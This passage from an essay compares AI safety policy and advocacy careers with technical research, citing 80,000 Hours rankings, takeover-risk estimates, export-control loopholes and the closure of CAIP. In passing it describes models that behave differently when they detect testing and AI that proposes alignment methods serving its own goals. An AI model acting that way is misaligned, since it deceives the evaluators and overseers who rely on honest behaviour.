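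He then uses estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, to suggest how much political will is worth. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as now, and 7% with a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown. He has since raised the second figure to about 19%, which lowers the relative reduction in risk from 84% to 58%. Either reduction would be huge, but it would come from a treaty between great powers. The value of one more advocate therefore depends on how much they change the chance of getting that treaty, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

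The essay's evidence on persuasion is mixed. A study by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The essay concludes that officials need to hear the message repeatedly from different people, which would take many more advocates, but the result could also mean that each advocate achieves very little. In Canada, Samuel Buteau, working alone for the campaign group ControlAI, put together a cross-party group of members of parliament who signed a statement on superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. The essay's author chose this example because it went well, so it shows what one advocate can achieve but may not be typical.

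### How 80,000 Hours ranks the two paths

80,000 Hours ranked policy above technical research in its 2018 list and later reversed the order. In late August 2024, its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* moved AI governance and policy back to first place and technical safety research to second.

Some of 80,000 Hours' reasons were that policy work could achieve more. Governments seemed readier to act, and policy could reduce misuse and other dangers as well as misalignment. Even if researchers found a technical solution, companies might need rules to make them use it consistently. Other reasons had more to do with a shortage of people. Governance was the less developed field, the number of jobs in it was growing particularly fast, and industry had begun pushing back, so sensible proposals might need more advocates. 80,000 Hours also knew many people with technical track records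 who were moving into governance because they thought they could do more good there. It still called technical research extremely valuable and the best choice for many people who are good at it.

By June 2026, 80,000 Hours no longer ranked the paths by number. Its *Top career paths* lists more than 20 and labels six as a "key bottleneck", including technical governance (technical work on policy problems), AI safety fieldbuilding, grantmaking and scaling organisations. Technical safety research doesn't have the label, and neither do advocacy, policy research or policy jobs in the US government.

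So the current list doesn't support a general claim that policy is shorter of people than technical work. It suggests a shortage of people who can work in both fields, and of people who can find, fund and manage everyone else. 80,000 Hours considers advocacy neglected, but rates it as "sometimes recommended", depending on personal fit.

### The case for technical work

The best argument for technical work is that nobody has a reliable method for aligning systems far more capable than today's. A government that stopped a dangerous project would still need to know what would make the next one safe. Greenblatt's international agreement helps partly by giving researchers time to apply their work. If there are too few researchers, or they make no progress, the delay achieves much less.

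Dickens agrees that alignment is nowhere near solved, but uses this as a reason to be more optimistic about policy. That doesn't quite follow, because the distance to a complete solution is a poor guide to how much one more researcher would add. A hard problem can have plenty of useful work left in it, such as better monitoring that catches half of the failures. The difficulty matters more if it means that most new researchers make no progress at all.

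Policy also depends on technical details that political will can't provide. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* gives the example of US controls on selling advanced AI chips to China. In October 2022 the US government barred companies from exporting chips above a set performance threshold. Within months Nvidia had a new chip for Chinese customers, with the same underlying design but one specification changed just enough to fall under the threshold. US politicians were willing to act. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close another loophole, which let companies use controlled chips remotely through the cloud.

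The same problem will come up with rules for testing models. If a law banned the release of any model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, regulators would need a test that can distinguish such a model from one that merely repeats a textbook. The test would also have to work on models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Without such a test, the law would either block harmless models or let dangerous ones through. More advocates could help pass the law, but developing the test is technical work.

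This argument is stronger for technical work on policy problems, much of which is itself applied policy work, than for alignment research in general. Many alignment projects will never help a regulator. They may still be worth doing if, as Green-Lowe expects, companies adopt good safety techniques without a law requiring them to, but the SaferAI scores suggest that companies don't do this reliably.

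### Early laws and clumsy advocacy

Some people think more policy workers would do harm if they acted too early. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports Dean Ball's objection, which is partly about bad rules becoming permanent and partly about who would run them. He takes superintelligence fairly seriously, but thinks the US government is incompetent and self-serving enough that light regulation is safer. His view is easier to reconcile with sending people into government than with hiring lobbyists, because more competent officials might fix that problem, while more advocates wouldn't.

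The American response to the opioid epidemic shows how a popular law can miss the main problem. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, Congress passed major legislation in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions. Deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally made fentanyl had become the main cause. The laws had some good provisions, and the epidemic might have been worse without them. An AI law could fail similarly if it regulated large training runs but the danger came from elsewhere, such as many smaller models working together.

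Dickens is less worried, because legislators can pass another law if the first one doesn't work well. Early environmental laws were weak, for example, and later ones strengthened them. He briefly reviewed historical cases and thought weak rules led to stronger ones more often than not, though he also found cases where they didn't. His examples are more reassuring about rules that are too weak than about rules that point in the wrong direction, which Flynn warned would be hard to reverse.

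Clumsy advocacy can also do harm even when no law results. It can make officials less willing to meet the next group and turn AI safety into a partisan issue. Some people think the latter happened when advocates worked closely with the Biden administration, since many Republicans then opposed whatever the administration had supported. Others who have dealt with Republican staff found the opposition fairly shallow, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act now has a sponsor from each party.

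*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* summarises another way to fail, described by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Raising awareness backfires, in his view, when advocates have no concrete proposals, because the people they alarm may respond by racing or founding new AI companies. He gives OpenAI as an example. The essay partly agrees but argues that advocates now have plenty of specific requests. Dickens similarly thinks that much past advocacy backfired, because people told the world that AI was important when they should have said it was dangerous.

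Dickens's evidence that advocacy can work comes from his earlier research on protests, which found that peaceful ones increased public support. He infers that milder kinds of advocacy probably don't backfire either, but admits he has no direct evidence. This is a big leap, because a protest tries to influence thousands of strangers, while a lobbyist may need the trust of one committee aide for years. He also says that some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default, and that he doesn't understand why.

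These risks don't show that policy has enough people. They make the quality of new workers more important, and they are a stronger argument for training advocates than for having none. Technical work has risks too. One respondent to the leaders' survey thought that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies, so some of the people they train probably end up helping to build more powerful systems.

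### Jobs, applicants and pay

If policy were short of people in the ordinary economic sense, employers would have trouble filling posts. 80,000 Hours says there are far more open roles in technical governance than people qualified to fill them. Applicants don't need to be leading researchers, and a computer science degree is often enough for policymakers in Washington to value their knowledge highly. *Technical governance* doesn't give the number of vacancies or applicants, so the size of the gap is unknown.

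This shortage doesn't seem to be new. *Some talent needs in AI governance*, based on interviews with a small number of people hiring at think tanks, research organisations and AI companies, found a particular lack of technical researchers who could work on poorly defined questions. Such a researcher might start with a vague worry about verifying a treaty and work out which measurements inspectors would have to take.

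The evidence on advocates is more mixed. 80,000 Hours has heard that advocacy groups sometimes struggle to find great candidates, partly because advocacy lacks the established training programmes that researchers have. But it also warns that the job market is small and that people without relevant experience may find it hard to get a full-time post. Both can be true, because a group looking for someone with ten years in Congress may search for months while turning down dozens of enthusiastic graduates.

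Technical organisations have a similar problem. In winter and spring 2024 MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, interviewed 31 people in the field about what technical teams needed. Organisations with fewer than ten staff and safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted "iterators", who are good at running experiments and improving on the results. But organisations with 10 to 30 staff needed "amplifiers", who manage and support other researchers, more than iterators.

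Those interviews are over two years old, and AI can now do much more of the work of running experiments. The need for managers may have lasted longer than the need for people to do that work. In more recent interviews, hiring managers, mostly on the technical side, describe many talented junior researchers entering the field and organisations hiring very selectively. Some people who run training programmes think one of the largest shortages is of generalists, such as programme managers and founders. Fellowships give young people a clear route into technical and policy research, but there is hardly any route into running programmes or organisations.

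Pay is weak evidence of which field is shorter of people. In summer 2026 Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised research scholar posts at GovAI for £75,000 to £103,500, or typically $100,000 to $165,000 in Washington. It also listed a senior job coordinating American AI governance groups at $132,675. These are good salaries for research or charity work, but frontier AI companies pay technical staff much more, according to 80,000 Hours, and the gap grows with seniority.

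AI companies offer high pay mostly to compete for people who can build AI, which good safety researchers often can. This makes technical people expensive to hire for both safety and policy work, but it isn't evidence of a shortage of safety researchers in particular, and it doesn't tell someone who can do both kinds of work which field needs them more. A rise in policy salaries over several years would be more informative than any single year's figures.

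Shortages differ more clearly by type of worker than by field. Employers seem to be short of experienced advocates, managers who can train others, and technical people willing to work on policy. Nothing suggests a similar shortage of junior policy researchers, who can apply to several fellowships but compete with many other applicants. So a recent graduate who hears that "policy is understaffed" could easily spend a year applying for research posts without success.

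### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

Green-Lowe's advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), shut down in 2025 because it ran out of money. In two years, its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, drafted model laws and organised eight briefings on Capitol Hill. A former employee says that congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to three draft bills, and that these made the bills noticeably better for safety. CAIP's ten or so staff wanted to continue, so in this case, at least, the field had willing advocates but not the money to pay them.

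Policy may be short of funding rather than people. Donors gave CAIP six-figure sums in 2024 but mostly turned it down in 2025, which is hard to explain if they badly wanted more advocates. Some funders worry that advocacy will entrench bad laws or make AI partisan, so they demand outstanding leaders before they will pay for it. American tax law is another obstacle, because donations to non-profits that can lobby without tight limits aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations find it hard to give to them.

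But CAIP hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two early members left. Several people who know the funders thought these problems explained CAIP's lack of funding better than any general opposition to advocacy did. Other advocacy groups kept their funding, which supports that explanation. The head of CeSIA, however, thought CAIP's strategy looked sound and didn't understand why nobody funded it.

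Memos from the 2026 summit show broad agreement that a shortage of talent, not funding, now limits AI safety. "Talent" here probably means people whom funders would trust to start and run an organisation, which would explain the apparent conflict with what happened to CAIP. On that reading, donors have money for advocacy but can't find enough leaders they are willing to back. The lack of leaders then limits the number of posts, so few people gain the experience they need to become leaders.

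The right response depends on the person. A donor who thinks funders are too cautious can fund a group like CAIP and create jobs for people who already want them. A former senior congressional aide could start a new group, and might employ ten people who would otherwise work in another field. One more junior applicant would mostly displace another, but that isn't a reason to prefer alignment research, because technical organisations also have a limited number of junior posts.

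### If AI can do part of the work

AI may soon do much of the research in both fields. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that this will make advocacy relatively more important, because AI can speed up technical safety work and come up with policy ideas but won't, by default, speed up agreement between people. It also says that officials pay little attention even to forecasters with excellent records. If a better argument isn't enough to persuade officials now, AI that produces more good arguments may not help much.

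How automation affects the need for technical researchers depends on how much supervision the AI requires. Suppose again that a field's value grows with the logarithm of the work done in it. If AI makes each of the 604 technical staff in McAleese's count ten times as productive, one more researcher adds ten times as much work, but the total is also ten times as large, so hiring her is as valuable as before.

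If AI instead does the equivalent of another 604 people's work with hardly any supervision, the total doubles. A new researcher still adds only one person's work, so her value halves. If nothing changes in policy, the threshold for preferring an extra policy worker falls from about 0.8 to about 0.4.

The first case seems more accurate as long as people still have to choose the questions and check the answers. Checking could even become the hardest part, because an AI that proposes a method for aligning its successors may be wrong, or may be misaligned and propose a method that serves its own goals. People who can recognize a bad proposal would then be more valuable than they are today. At the 2026 summit, some attendees thought that using AI for alignment research was a workable strategy, while others doubted that it differed much from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

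The claim about agreement between people also needs some qualification. AI can already help an advocate draft a bill, prepare for a hearing or write 500 different letters, and industry lobbyists can use it for the same things. But it can't easily replace a personal relationship. 80,000 Hours points out that politicians have too little time to learn every subject and rely heavily on people they trust. An official may accept an AI's summary of a bill and still want to ask someone she has known for years whether to vote for it. That makes experienced advocates hard to replace, but it helps new ones less, since officials don't know them yet.

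Training time matters too if AI is improving quickly. The median respondent to the leaders' survey gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, defined as AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 would finish only two years before that. 80,000 Hours suggests people without the right background for advocacy could spend about a year building experience in a job such as legislative staffing or public relations. Some technical jobs don't require a doctorate, and a year isn't enough to become a trusted adviser. But someone equally suited to both fields who expects AGI by 2033 has a reason to choose the job she could do well soonest.
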